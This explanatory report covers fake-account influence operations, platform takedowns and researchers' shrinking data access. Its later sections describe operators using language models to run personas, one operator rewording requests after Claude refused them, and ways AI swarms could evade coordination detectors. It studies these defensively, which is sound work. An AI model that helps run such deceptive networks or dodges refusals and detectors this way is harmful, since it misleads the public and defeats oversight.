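Twitter opened that archive in October 2018, and researchers later used it to test their detectors. KQED reports that in August 2019 the company suspended around 200,000 accounts over a campaign to discredit the Hong Kong protests. Twitter released the posts of only 936 of them, the most active part of the campaign, which let outsiders study what those accounts had done.

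Much of the outside analysis came from the Stanford Internet Observatory. DiResta writes that the observatory published more than 70 studies of takedowns and influence operations between 2019 and 2024, including one on campaigns by contractors linked to the Pentagon. The researchers asked whom the accounts impersonated, how they coordinated and whether anyone paid attention.

In December 2021 Twitter announced a research consortium that would give approved members data on removals of state-backed campaigns and on other kinds of removal. Limiting access reduced the privacy risks of open publication, but it also let Twitter choose who could check its work.

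On 26 October 2022 the consortium's members received posts from the six networks that had targeted the American midterm elections. Elon Musk bought Twitter the next day. Stanford and DFRLab published their analysis on 1 November, a week before the vote. DiResta describes the takedown that X announced in August 2026 as its first public one in years.

### Less data and higher prices

Until Twitter ended free access to its data in 2023, approved academics could collect up to 10 million tweets a month. The new basic package cost $100 a month for 10,000 tweets, and *Wired* reported that packages for large customers started at $42,000 a month. Nizzoli and colleagues had used 11.3 million tweets to map coordination in the 2019 British election. Collecting that many would take two months under the old academic allowance and about 94 years on the basic package.

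Facebook's own research tool, CrowdTangle, tracked public posts on Facebook and Instagram and the reactions they received. CooRnet, the program that looked for Pages repeatedly sharing the same links, got its data from CrowdTangle. Meta closed the tool in August 2024, less than three months before the American presidential election. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, is open to approved academic and non-profit researchers but not to most commercial newsrooms, many of which had used CrowdTangle.

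Platforms and researchers also began to work together less closely. In a 2024 Press Herald article about fake accounts posting on American politics, DiResta said Twitter, now X, did not seem to be acting even on networks that other companies had identified. The article also described an account, allegedly run by China's Ministry of Public Security, that was still on the platform ten months after American prosecutors had taken action.

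### The dispute over lawful speech

Commercial decisions and political opposition both contributed to the decline. Many American conservatives came to see research on online manipulation as a way for the government to suppress lawful opinions. Their main example was the Election Integrity Partnership, which Stanford started in 2020 with the University of Washington, Graphika and DFRLab. Its members looked for false or misleading claims about voting and reported some of them to the platforms.

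The US Constitution generally prevents officials from ordering a company to delete lawful posts. Critics argue that officials got around this by sending tips to the partnership, which passed them to the platforms. A company that fears new regulation may also treat an official's suggestion as a demand.

In November 2023 Republican staff on the House Judiciary Committee published emails and records of the partnership's reports to support this argument. Critics can also cite the partnership's own final report, according to which platforms acted on 35% of the links it flagged. They removed 13% of the flagged links and labelled most of the others they acted on. The same figures show that the companies often rejected the partnership's concerns.

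Critics also cite a letter that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, sent the committee in August 2024. He wrote that officials had repeatedly pressured the company to remove posts about Covid, including humour and satire. The letter is evidence of direct government pressure, but not of researchers' involvement.

In 2024, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in a related case, *Murthy v. Missouri*, that the plaintiffs had no right to sue because they hadn't shown that government pressure had caused the restrictions on their posts or was likely to cause more. The Court therefore did not decide whether the officials had broken the law, though both sides have since said the outcome supports their view.

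The argument resumed in August 2026, when Sarah Rogers, a senior State Department official, released screenshots of documents from the Global Engagement Center, a former department unit set up to counter foreign propaganda. Rogers said they showed that the center had been "heavily involved" in "censorship-by-proxy" during the 2020 election.

DiResta, who helped run the partnership, replied by linking to the full documents, which the House committee's chairman had released three years earlier. She said the center sent 15 tips relevant to the partnership's election work, and 13 mentioned foreign state media. The partnership thought nine were worth raising with a platform. The center did not ask for anything to be removed in any of the tips, and the platforms ignored some of what the partnership sent them.

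DiResta was defending her own work, but anyone can check her count against the documents. If her count is right, the screenshots are poor evidence of a large censorship operation by the center. But it covers only one government office, and it doesn't settle whether a university group should report lawful posts by Americans to the companies that can remove them.

That objection is much weaker against the analysis of takedowns, because Stanford studied archived networks that platforms had already removed. The political campaign still damaged both kinds of work.

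In June 2024, news outlets reported that Stanford was winding down much of its Internet Observatory, whose leading researchers had left or were leaving. DiResta blames political pressure. Stanford denied dismantling the Observatory and said its work on child safety would continue, but acknowledged that the founding grants were running out. By then, lawsuits and congressional inquiries had cost the university a great deal in legal fees.

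Congress let the Global Engagement Center's authority expire in December 2024, and the State Department closed the small office that had replaced it in April 2025. The Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February 2025, and in August the director of national intelligence announced deep cuts to a centre that coordinated intelligence on foreign influence.

With these closures, the platforms also lost a source of leads. In September 2020, for instance, an FBI tip helped Facebook and Twitter find accounts promoting Peace Data, a false news site run by people linked to the Internet Research Agency. Some demand for this work has since returned. DiResta writes that five days after Rogers released her screenshots, a State Department contractor advertised for researchers who could map bot networks and work with academics.

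### Europe's legal right of access

The European Union has tried to replace voluntary access with a legal right. Its Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess "systemic risks" and report what they do about them. These risks can include foreign governments' use of fake accounts to influence opinion. Article 40 is meant to let researchers check the platforms' reports.

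Paragraph 12 of the article requires platforms to give qualified researchers, without undue delay, data that is already public, such as posts and their like counts. A removed account's posts are no longer public, so paragraph 12 is of little use for checking a takedown.

Paragraph 4 covers internal data. The European Commission adopted detailed rules for it in July 2025, and they took effect on 29 October. An application works roughly as follows:

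1. A researcher describes the project, the risk in the EU that it addresses and the data it needs. The researcher must also be independent of commercial interests, protect the data and publish the results free of charge.
2. The regulator in the country where the platform has its European base decides whether to approve the application. For X, Meta and TikTok, that country is Ireland.
3. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, but only if it doesn't have the data or if sharing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information.
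4. The platform provides the data, if necessary in a secure system that researchers can use but not copy from.

The rules' examples include records of moderated content, so a researcher could in principle ask for a sample of removed accounts and estimate how many were real people. A platform might object that its detection records would help operators avoid detection. Facebook kept SynchroTrap's thresholds secret because of this concern. But checking a sample of removed accounts doesn't necessarily require knowing the thresholds.

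On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the Digital Services Act. One of the three breaches concerned researchers' access to public data. X's terms forbade researchers from collecting the data themselves, and the Commission found that X's process for requesting it put unnecessary barriers in their way. The other two breaches concerned X's paid blue check marks and its records of advertisements. American officials called the fine an attack on American companies. Later that month the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor opinions. The five included a former EU commissioner and the heads of groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation.

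Access was still difficult ten months after the fine. Holnburger (2026) reports in *Sand im Getriebe der Desinfomaschine?* that Article 40 procedures are often slow and that platforms frequently refuse applications. The procedures are also designed for specific research projects, so they are poorly suited to checking a claim that has spread over a weekend. EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026) describes the Commission's enforcement of the act as understaffed.

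The right also covers only research on risks to the EU. Researchers anywhere in the world may apply, but one studying a network that posted only about an American election would struggle to show such a risk.

### What X disclosed in 2026

Both of X's large announcements in 2026 concerned American politics. In the first, on 27 August, it said that 200 of the 200,000 accounts in the suspected Chinese farm had posted about AI and energy policy in a way that "could manipulate a legitimate debate". According to Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026), the posts were about electricity prices and strain on the grid, and included cartoons of data-centre operators getting rich at the public's expense.

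X didn't name any accounts or operators or say how many people had seen the posts. It also didn't explain the link to China or what the other 199,800 accounts had been doing. The outcome was also unclear. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* described the announcement as a takedown, while Axios wrote that nobody knew what action, if any, X would take.

TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked* describes how Darren Linvill of Clemson University tested part of the claim. X had published a few screenshots, one of which showed an obscure hashtag, "capacityauction". Linvill searched for it in a Clemson system that keeps data from suspended accounts and found 90 posts, all from January. He identified at least 59 of the accounts. Each had posted two or three times before X suspended it, and none had received any engagement.

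Linvill concluded that "no real humans saw these posts". That goes slightly beyond his evidence, since people can see a post without reacting to it. He had also found fewer than a third of the 200 accounts, and those that used other hashtags may have reached more people. X, whose own announcement received 3.2 million views, could have shown whether people saw the posts by publishing their view counts.

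The screenshots also matched a campaign that OpenAI had described in June under the name "Data Center Bandwagon". Its operators had used ChatGPT to write comments blaming data centres for rising household bills, and posted them beside links to real news stories. OpenAI's report described the methods more fully than X did. TNW adds that the operators wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese and used VPNs to get around restrictions in mainland China. This supports a link to China but does not show that the government directed the campaign.

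Samuel Woolley, who studies propaganda at the University of Pittsburgh, told reporters that every report he had seen on Chinese propaganda about data centres came from a technology company with an interest in building them. Musk's companies also depend on data centres. The findings may still be true, and Linvill's search confirmed that the accounts existed. But these interests are a good reason to want the underlying data, especially since X announced the campaign about seven months after the posts Linvill found, while politicians were debating limits on construction. In a University of Pennsylvania survey that month, 61% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area.

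The October announcement was even harder to check. X said it had suspended 13,000 accounts linked to Iran, China and Russia, and that the accounts had used false identities to post about candidates "across the political spectrum" before the midterm elections. Sunil (2026), in *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations*, notes that X did not say how many accounts came from each country, and said only that it had found them through "proactive sweeps and investigations".

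Earlier disclosures gave outsiders much more to work with:

| Disclosure | Accounts | What the company released |
|---|---|---|
| October 2018, Russia and Iran | 4,611 | All their posts, to anyone |
| August 2019, Hong Kong protests | About 200,000 | Posts of 936 accounts, to anyone |
| October 2022, US midterms | 1,955 | Posts, to approved researchers |
| August 2026, US data centres | About 200,000 | A short description and some screenshots |
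| October 2026, US midterms | 13,000 | A total and three countries of origin |

Meta publishes more than X. Besides its reports on individual networks, it releases machine-readable lists of "threat indicators", such as the web addresses an operation used. Other companies can search for the same addresses on their own services, which is useful against a campaign like Doppelganger that keeps creating false news sites. The lists are less useful for checking Meta itself. An address shows what a network was promoting, but real people can share a false news site too, so outsiders need to see the accounts to know whether Meta removed real people.

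Outsiders can also test platforms without needing permission, as the NATO researchers did by buying fake engagement, but such tests can't verify a platform's claims about a particular political network.

### Did drone strikes silence Russian bots?

Without good data, false claims about fake accounts can also spread quickly. One was that Ukrainian drone strikes on three Yandex data centres, between 7 and 11 October 2026, had silenced Russian accounts backing the German party AfD, Reform UK and Donald Trump. Graphika counted 6.3 million views for six of the most popular posts making this claim. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, also promoted it.

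The most common evidence was a genuine chart from the internet company Cloudflare, which showed automated traffic from Yandex's network falling to 0.4% of its recent peak. The chart counted visits to websites by openly automated programs, mainly the crawler that collects pages for Yandex's search engine, and did not measure social media accounts. Holnburger explains that people had confused two meanings of "bot". One version, with 674,000 views, had the Reform UK logo beside the chart, though the chart contained no data about the party.

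Graphika compared the claims with its own records of political communities. On Sunday 11 October, 1,022 accounts in its AfD communities published 40,365 posts, 4% fewer than the 42,040 published by 1,037 accounts a week earlier. That fall was well within the usual variation, since the Sunday total had changed by as much as 38% from one week to the next during the previous 11 weeks. The clearest declines Graphika saw were in Russian-speaking communities, which the viral posts hadn't mentioned.

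These figures contradict the claim of a collapse. A Czech member of the European Parliament had shared an unsourced chart in which activity around the AfD fell by 30% and then 56%. But Graphika's totals normally vary so much that they can't rule out a small effect. If Russian operators had written 3% of the posts and then stopped, the change would have been too small to notice.

Two other monitoring groups reached different conclusions. *Russia-linked bot networks kept their weekly rhythm after drone strikes* (Vivdych, 2026) reported that LetsData saw no break in the usual pattern of the networks it follows. A month later, *Did drone strikes on Yandex slow Russian bots?* (Vivdych, 2026) described a study by the Ukrainian group CAT-UA, which found that on 8 and 11 October, when strikes had halted Yandex data centres, pro-Kremlin messages fell on three of the five topics it tracked.

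The later finding is weak evidence of a partial dip. If each topic were equally likely to rise or fall on any day, and the topics moved independently, at least three of the five would fall on both days about one time in ten. This calculation ignores how far the topics fell, which could make the evidence stronger. The topics could also have moved together for other reasons, such as a change in the news.

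Much of the remaining support came from people who felt that social media had become more pleasant. DiResta (2026), in *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?*, links the difficulty of checking such impressions to the platforms' restrictions on data. Graphika could respond within days because it was already following the communities. A researcher starting from nothing would have had to pay for the posts or apply for access.

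## Accounts written by language models, 2023 to 2026

Operators began using language models to write posts while researchers were losing access to data. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, can write about almost any subject from a short instruction. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months an operator was using it to write posts for more than a thousand fake accounts.

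### What an operator gains

Operators used to choose between copying posts and paying writers. Copies cost almost nothing but look alike. Original posts required staff, which is partly why the Internet Research Agency (IRA) needed hundreds of employees. With a language model, one person can produce hundreds of differently worded posts in an afternoon, including in languages they don't speak. The model can also use the post it is answering, so the reply fits the conversation. If the operator stores a description of each account, such as a nurse from Leeds, the account's posts will stay consistent with it from week to week.

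Suppose one fake account in the street debate writes "Close the street so our children can breathe", and a second posts the same sentence with "kids" instead of "children". The two comments share seven of nine distinct words, a Jaccard similarity of 0.78. A language model might give the second account "My daughter has asthma and traffic makes it worse", which has no words in common with the first comment, so the similarity is 0. A program that compares meanings might still match the two comments, but it would also match comments from real parents.

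The operator's two accounts still have to comment on the same page. If they do it from one phone, a minute apart, the new wording doesn't hide the connection.

| Evidence | Effect of a language model |
|---|---|
| Copied or nearly copied posts | Much weaker |
| Poor grammar and foreign phrasing | Much weaker |
| Stolen profile photographs | Weaker if the operator also generates faces, since there is no original to find |
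| Shared targets, such as one page or link | Mostly unchanged, because a client wants attention for particular things |
| Similar timing | Weaker only if the operator also spreads out the activity |
| Shared devices and internet addresses | Unchanged |
| Accounts registered in batches | Unchanged |

### Error messages from 1,140 accounts

Researchers found the first large network of accounts written by a language model because its operator carelessly let some bots tweet ChatGPT's refusals. ChatGPT often refused forbidden requests with a stock reply that included the words "as an AI language model". Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched Twitter for the phrase and found 9,112 accounts that had used it between October 2022 and April 2023.

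Most of these accounts probably belonged to people sharing something ChatGPT had told them. But some of the likely bots kept linking to the same three websites, which posed as news publishers. Yang and Menczer picked out the 1,140 accounts that had linked to any of the three and named the network fox8 after one of the sites. The network mainly promoted cryptocurrency.

The accounts looked ordinary individually, averaging 74 followers and 150 tweets. Most were over seven years old, and many posted selfies stolen from other sites. The connections among them looked much less natural. Each followed about 14 of the others, with little variation, and a pair of them was about 12 times as likely to have exchanged replies as a pair of other accounts that had posted the phrase. The three websites shared an internet address and had registration dates within two days of one another.

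The researchers found 1,205 tweets that revealed the use of a language model, and 81% of them were refusals to write something harmful. Harmless requests rarely produce a refusal, so this percentage doesn't mean that most of the operator's requests were harmful.

Tools that judged accounts or texts one at a time did badly:

- Botometer rated almost all the bots as human. With a cut-off of 2.5 out of 5, its recall was close to zero.
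- GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI-written text, gave scores near zero even to the tweets containing refusals.
- OpenAI's own detector did better when Yang and Menczer averaged its scores over each account's tweets. On equal numbers of bots and humans, the best cut-off gave an F1 of 0.84.

Yang and Menczer then tried the OpenAI detector on 1,986 randomly chosen Twitter accounts, and it flagged 815, or 41%. They inspected the 250 with the highest scores and found only a few that looked suspicious. Many had posted only one or two very short tweets, and the detector scored "thank you" and "amen" above the cut-off. The method was therefore almost useless on a real population, despite looking useful on a balanced test set, as Botometer had been in the studies of German party followers.

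Methods that compared accounts with one another did far better on the same network, fox8. In tests by Ariyarathne and colleagues, searches for shared retweets and for similar posting times were both almost perfect, but a search for shared hashtags caught only 21% of the bots. The search for shared retweets worked less well on the 32 covert campaigns, where its average F1 was 0.53.

The fox8 scores probably overstate how well these methods work. Yang and Menczer took the comparison tweets from collections made years before ChatGPT existed, to be sure that people had written them. Bots that tweeted in 2023 could hardly share retweets or posting times with people whose records ended years earlier, so the two groups were easy to separate.

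Yang and Menczer called fox8 "likely the tip of the iceberg" because a simple filter would have kept the refusals out of the tweets, leaving the researchers with no obvious place to start looking.

### From writing posts to running accounts

In the next well-documented case, Russian operators used AI at an earlier stage, to invent the people behind their accounts, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. American investigators searched the 968 accounts in July 2024. The FBI's director called the case the first disruption of a Russian-sponsored bot farm enhanced with generative AI. The better profiles did not hide the accounts' shared email servers, and X suspended the accounts that were still active.

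By 2025 at least one operator was using a language model to decide how its fake accounts reacted to other people's posts. *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), a report by Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes a business that ran more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook for clients in several countries. The operator gave each account a political persona, and its system used Claude to choose whether that persona should like, share, comment on or ignore each post it came across.

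Using a language model to choose which accounts like a post hinders detection more than using it to vary their wording. If a hundred accounts all like a client's post, that shared like connects them. If the model picks the twelve whose personas would plausibly like it, and a different twelve for the next post, fewer pairs of accounts have many likes in common. The operator's accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real users, but none of their posts went viral. Anthropic thought the operator was aiming for steady contact with real users rather than viral posts. It could not confirm whether any government was a client.

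OpenAI has described similar operations in its threat reports. In June 2025 it reported on an operation of Chinese origin, which it named Sneer Review. The operators used ChatGPT to write both posts and the replies to them, to make it look as if a discussion was under way. They also used it to draft a performance review of their own work. A year later, OpenAI described another example, the "Data Center Bandwagon" campaign.

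Chinese companies have also built such systems for sale. In August 2025 researchers at Vanderbilt University publicised leaked internal documents from GoLaxy, a company with links to the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The documents described a system that would collect data on individuals, profile them and use AI to write messages suited to each. They referred to work on Hong Kong and Taiwan, and to profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress. GoLaxy denied the allegations. The documents are good evidence of what the company wanted to offer, but companies can exaggerate in sales material, and the researchers had no proof that GoLaxy had run a campaign aimed at Americans.

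### An experiment on Reddit users

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI-written accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters who change their minds award a "delta" to the comment that persuaded them, which the researchers used to measure persuasion.

They posted more than 1,700 comments and randomly assigned each discussion to one of three approaches:

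| How the model wrote the comment | Share of comments that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| From the post, plus a guess at the poster's age, sex, politics and other traits | 18% |
| From the post alone | 17% |
| After training on comments that had earned deltas before | 9% |
| Ordinary users, for comparison | About 3% |

Guessing the poster's traits added almost nothing, so the advantage seems to have come from the model's arguments and invented experience. The comparison with ordinary users is weaker than the one among the three approaches, because ordinary users chose which posts to answer and many put little effort into their replies. A delta also records only that someone said their mind had changed, in a forum devoted to changing one's mind, and nobody checked whether the change lasted. The researchers wrote in their draft paper that no user had raised the concern that AI might have written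 the comments.

The moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them afterwards, and they objected strongly. The forum's users had not consented to take part, and its rules banned undisclosed AI comments. Some of the accounts had claimed to be a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. In their instructions to one model, the researchers had falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

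The researchers replied that the subject was too important to leave unstudied and that a person had reviewed every comment before it was posted. A university ethics committee had advised them beforehand to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, Reddit threatened legal action, and the team decided not to publish.

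The results remain some of the only field evidence on how persuasive such accounts are. But people on r/changemyview had asked for counter-arguments, unlike the voters who came across IRA tweets, and an operator can't count on such a willing audience elsewhere.

### AI in every reported network

By 2026 the use of language models was routine. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It rates their reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from One, for content confined to a single community on a single platform, to Six. Four of the nine relied heavily on fake social media accounts:

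| Operator | Fake accounts | Use of Claude | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising agency in France | About 70 for invented news sites, and over 250 that commented | Writing and rewriting at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages | Two |
| Technology company in Istanbul, targeting Malaysia | About 1,000 on X | Building the software that ran the accounts, and rewriting news | Two |
| Person linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | About 300 | Managing the accounts, compiling files on critics and writing testimony for the UN | Three |
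| Unidentified person in Kenya | Not given | Writing tweets in batches of exactly 50 | One |

In the Kenyan case, a single request to Claude produced 50 tweets, the IRA's daily target for one employee. The operator told Claude to make the tweets look spontaneous and used the same template to advertise shops.

Producing more content did not bring these operations more readers, and Anthropic found that most of it attracted little or no real engagement. The operations with the widest reach supplied Claude's text to Russian state media or to a radio station in the Central African Republic, outlets that already had audiences. The Malaysian platform's dashboards recorded millions of views for one politician, but Anthropic could not verify the figure, and the software included a setting for the number of artificial views a client should receive.

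The French agency registered its sites' addresses within ten weeks and hosted the sites together, though they looked independent and argued for opposite sides in different countries. On 11 September 2025, the sites published articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another. The articles were nearly identical, though the agency had changed the tone of each for its audience.

Anthropic can see an operation while someone is still building it, which a social media platform usually can't. But Anthropic can't see what happens to the material after it leaves Claude and has to rely on others to find out. It also chose these cases because they were notable, so they are not a representative sample even of misuse of Claude.

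In August 2026, Meta said that every coordinated network it was reporting had used generative AI in some way its investigators could identify. This broad category includes networks with a few computer-generated profile pictures as well as networks in which software produced text, images and video.

The largest of these networks was the influence-for-hire operation run from Israel, from which Meta removed 215 Facebook accounts, 4 Pages and 1,044 Instagram accounts. The operators had set up Pages and Instagram accounts that posed as local news outlets, religious groups and activists in France, Britain, Australia, Iran, several African countries and the United States. In an arrangement they called "Mother-Child", they then connected a commercial AI service to clusters of simpler accounts, which automatically commented on the main accounts' posts to make them look popular.

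The network's comments referred to the subject of the post, so a reader would have had less reason to doubt them than the "Great post!" that an older amplifier account might write under everything. About 248,000 accounts followed the network on Instagram, though Meta did not say how many belonged to real people. The network spent about $100 on advertisements.

A network from Russia put more effort into its characters and achieved much less. It invented experts, gave them matching AI-generated photographs, videos, biographies and research papers, and built a fake think tank called the International Burke Institute around them. The network spent about $6,400 on advertisements, yet its Pages and its Instagram accounts each had only about 200 followers.

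### How much can run without people

In their 2025 test of platforms, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues also checked whether software could run a fake persona by itself. They filled a spreadsheet with descriptions of the posts they wanted. One program wrote the text, another made pictures of the same invented character, and a third turned some pictures into short videos. A commercial scheduling service then published everything on all the platforms in the experiment. After the set-up, nobody had to do anything. The team estimated that €10 would pay for thousands of images or hundreds of videos.

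The test showed that automatic publishing is cheap and easy, but posting to one's own page is the simplest part of running a fake account. The test did not include answering strangers, joining groups or coordinating many personas, and it did not measure whether anyone believed the posts.

The team found registration harder. Its software could create accounts automatically on TikTok, YouTube, X and Instagram, though X and Instagram put up more obstacles. Facebook and Bluesky immediately suspended the automatically created accounts. Sign-up checks can therefore still stop an operator whose posts would look normal.

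In a test of the harder tasks, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model did better than its predecessors but needed people to direct most steps, according to *Agentic Influence Campaigns*. It could not manage personas and networks effectively by itself or coordinate the delivery of posts, and outside evaluators agreed. The version with full safety training refused both test scenarios from the start, so the findings about ability must come from a version without that training. Stronger models have since appeared, so the test is a poor guide to what operators could do at the end of 2026.

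Real operators have already gone somewhat beyond scheduled posts. Supporters of an exiled Iranian opposition group shared an AI agent, a program that carries out a series of tasks with little supervision, and stored its instructions in reusable files. They had it imitate a real activist's writing, using about 8,400 of his Telegram posts, and then hold live political conversations with his contacts. Anthropic believes the contacts did not know they were talking to a program. People in the organisation still reviewed and approved material, so the group automated the writing more than the running of the campaign.

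### Fake accounts in other people's conversations

Cyabra, a company that sells tools for detecting fake accounts, compared bots from 2018 to 2023 with newer ones from 2024 and 2025 for the NATO centre's report. The older bots mostly posted on their own pages, used many hashtags and interacted with one another. The newer ones commented on posts that already had real readers, such as those by journalists, influencers and politicians. They interacted less with other fake accounts and relied less on hashtags.

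If this is right, it weakens two of the best clues to fox8, the dense links between its accounts and their routine exchange of replies. It would also make the newer accounts resemble the fake accounts on Renren, which had few links to one another.

In its main example, the discussion of a Russian drone incursion into Poland in September 2025, Cyabra judged 22% of 3,622 profiles, or about 800, to be inauthentic. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues give no error rates for Cyabra's proprietary method, so the figure has the same weakness as the early Botometer counts. If the method caught 80% of fake profiles but also flagged 10% of real ones, the true share of fakes would be about 17%. If it flagged 20% of real profiles, the true share would be about 3%.

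Cyabra's analysts reviewed the findings by hand, but people often can't identify such accounts either. The company also reported that the Polish accounts varied their style but still showed coordinated timing. This suggests that the operators' changes hid the accounts from ordinary readers better than from investigators who measure timing.

### The dispute over AI swarms

Meta believes defenders still have the advantage, but expects it to be temporary. It says it found all the networks in its August 2026 report through behaviour, technical traces and links between accounts, which are hard to disguise completely even with AI. It has not yet seen operators extensively use AI agents that plan and adapt by themselves.

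*How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, published in *Science* in January 2026, argues that the next kind of network could escape these methods. Its 22 authors include Filippo Menczer, who helped develop Botometer and discover fox8. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that:

- keep lasting identities and memories
- work towards shared goals while varying their tone and content
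- adapt as people and platforms respond
- need little human supervision
- can operate on several platforms

The 22 researchers argue that agents with different personalities, slang and posting rhythms would not show the similarity that most coordination detectors look for. A swarm could also test many versions of a message and spread the most successful one far faster than a human team could. It could stay in a community for years rather than vanish after an election. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) extends the concern to democracy and development in Africa.

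Meta and the *Science* article contradict each other less than they seem to, because Meta describes networks it has caught, while the article mostly makes conditional claims about networks that may appear in the future. The main disagreement is over whether accounts can pursue a common goal without leaving evidence that connects them.

Operators who use language models to vary their accounts' wording probably can't hide the coordination completely. An operator who wants a false majority needs many accounts to support the same thing, in the same place, while people are still reading. Varying the words doesn't remove that overlap, and if the comments were spread over several weeks, many would appear after people had stopped reading.

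But language models can make the overlap harder to detect by adding unrelated posts to each account. For very little money, a model can write hundreds of the harmless everyday posts that IRA employees had to write by hand. Suppose two fake accounts have performed 20 actions each and six match. Their Jaccard similarity is 6/34, or 0.18. If each also performs 200 unrelated actions, the similarity falls to 6/434, or 0.01, and a detector with a fixed cut-off will probably miss them. The timing test by Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä ignores unshared actions, so it should be less affected, but a small group that coordinates loosely could still escape any reliable test.

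Simulations offer some evidence on whether AI agents leave traces. In 2025, researchers at the University of Southern California placed AI agents in a simulated social network and gave them a message to promote. Some agents knew only the goal, some also knew who their teammates were, and some could plan together. More organised agents synchronised their sharing more closely and wrote more similar messages. Telling the agents who their teammates were produced almost as much coordination as letting them plan.

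The agents organised themselves without a person directing each step, as the *Science* article predicted, but they also produced the kind of similarity that existing detectors look for. Their task was to spread a message, not to avoid detection, so a swarm designed to evade detectors might behave differently. The 22 researchers recommend testing detectors on simulations, because outsiders cannot observe how a real swarm makes decisions.

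Records of past takedowns can't show how common well-disguised networks are or how reliably behavioural detection finds them, because they include only networks that someone caught. Suppose 80 networks copy their posts and 20 use well-disguised AI agents. If a platform catches 60% of the first kind and 10% of the second, it will find 48 and 2. Disguised networks will make up 4% of those in its report, when their real share is 20%. Behavioural detection will also have found every network in the report, even though it missed 50 others.

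AI companies find a partly different set of operations from the one platforms find, because they can detect operators by the requests they send to a model rather than by how their accounts behave. The operations that Anthropic found this way were mostly unsuccessful, which supports Meta's view that better text alone achieves little. But an operator can run a freely available model on private machines, where no company sees the requests. The most capable operators have the strongest reasons to do this, so they may be missing from both sets.

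### AI on the side of the defenders

Language models can also help detect fake accounts. In a 2024 study called *What Does the Bot Say?*, Feng and colleagues trained language models on just 1,000 labelled accounts and beat the best existing bot detectors by up to 9.1%. They also used language models to rewrite bots' posts and change which accounts the bots followed, which reduced the performance of existing detectors by up to 29.6%. The tests used labelled collections of Twitter accounts, where bots are much more common than on a whole platform, so the improvement in detection may not carry over to real platforms.

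Meta says that in its work on terrorist and other dangerous groups, software that interprets images lets investigators find banned material and people at risk of recruitment about ten times faster. Meta gives no comparable figure for networks of fake accounts, and no error rate for either kind of work.

*How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* recommends that platforms continuously monitor live activity for unusual coordination and let outsiders audit the results. It also proposes optional "AI shields", which would label posts that probably came from a swarm and let users hide them. Such labels could go badly wrong, as the detector that flagged 41% of random Twitter accounts shows, and the paper warns that swarms might file false reports to get real opponents labelled. Requiring proof of personhood would avoid the need to judge the text, but a person can lend their credential to a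 program.

Their most contentious suggestion is that defenders could answer a campaign with openly labelled AI agents of their own. They call this perhaps the most dangerous of their proposals, because a government could use the same agents against its critics. They would allow it only under strict independent oversight.

AI companies can also refuse to help. Claude turned down some of the Malaysian operator's requests, including one for a document that Claude had identified as political defamation. The operator then reworded the requests in milder terms and kept building the system. Yang and Menczer predicted in 2023 that refusals would lead operators to use open models without such safeguards. The GoLaxy documents describe a system that used DeepSeek, a Chinese model that anyone can download.
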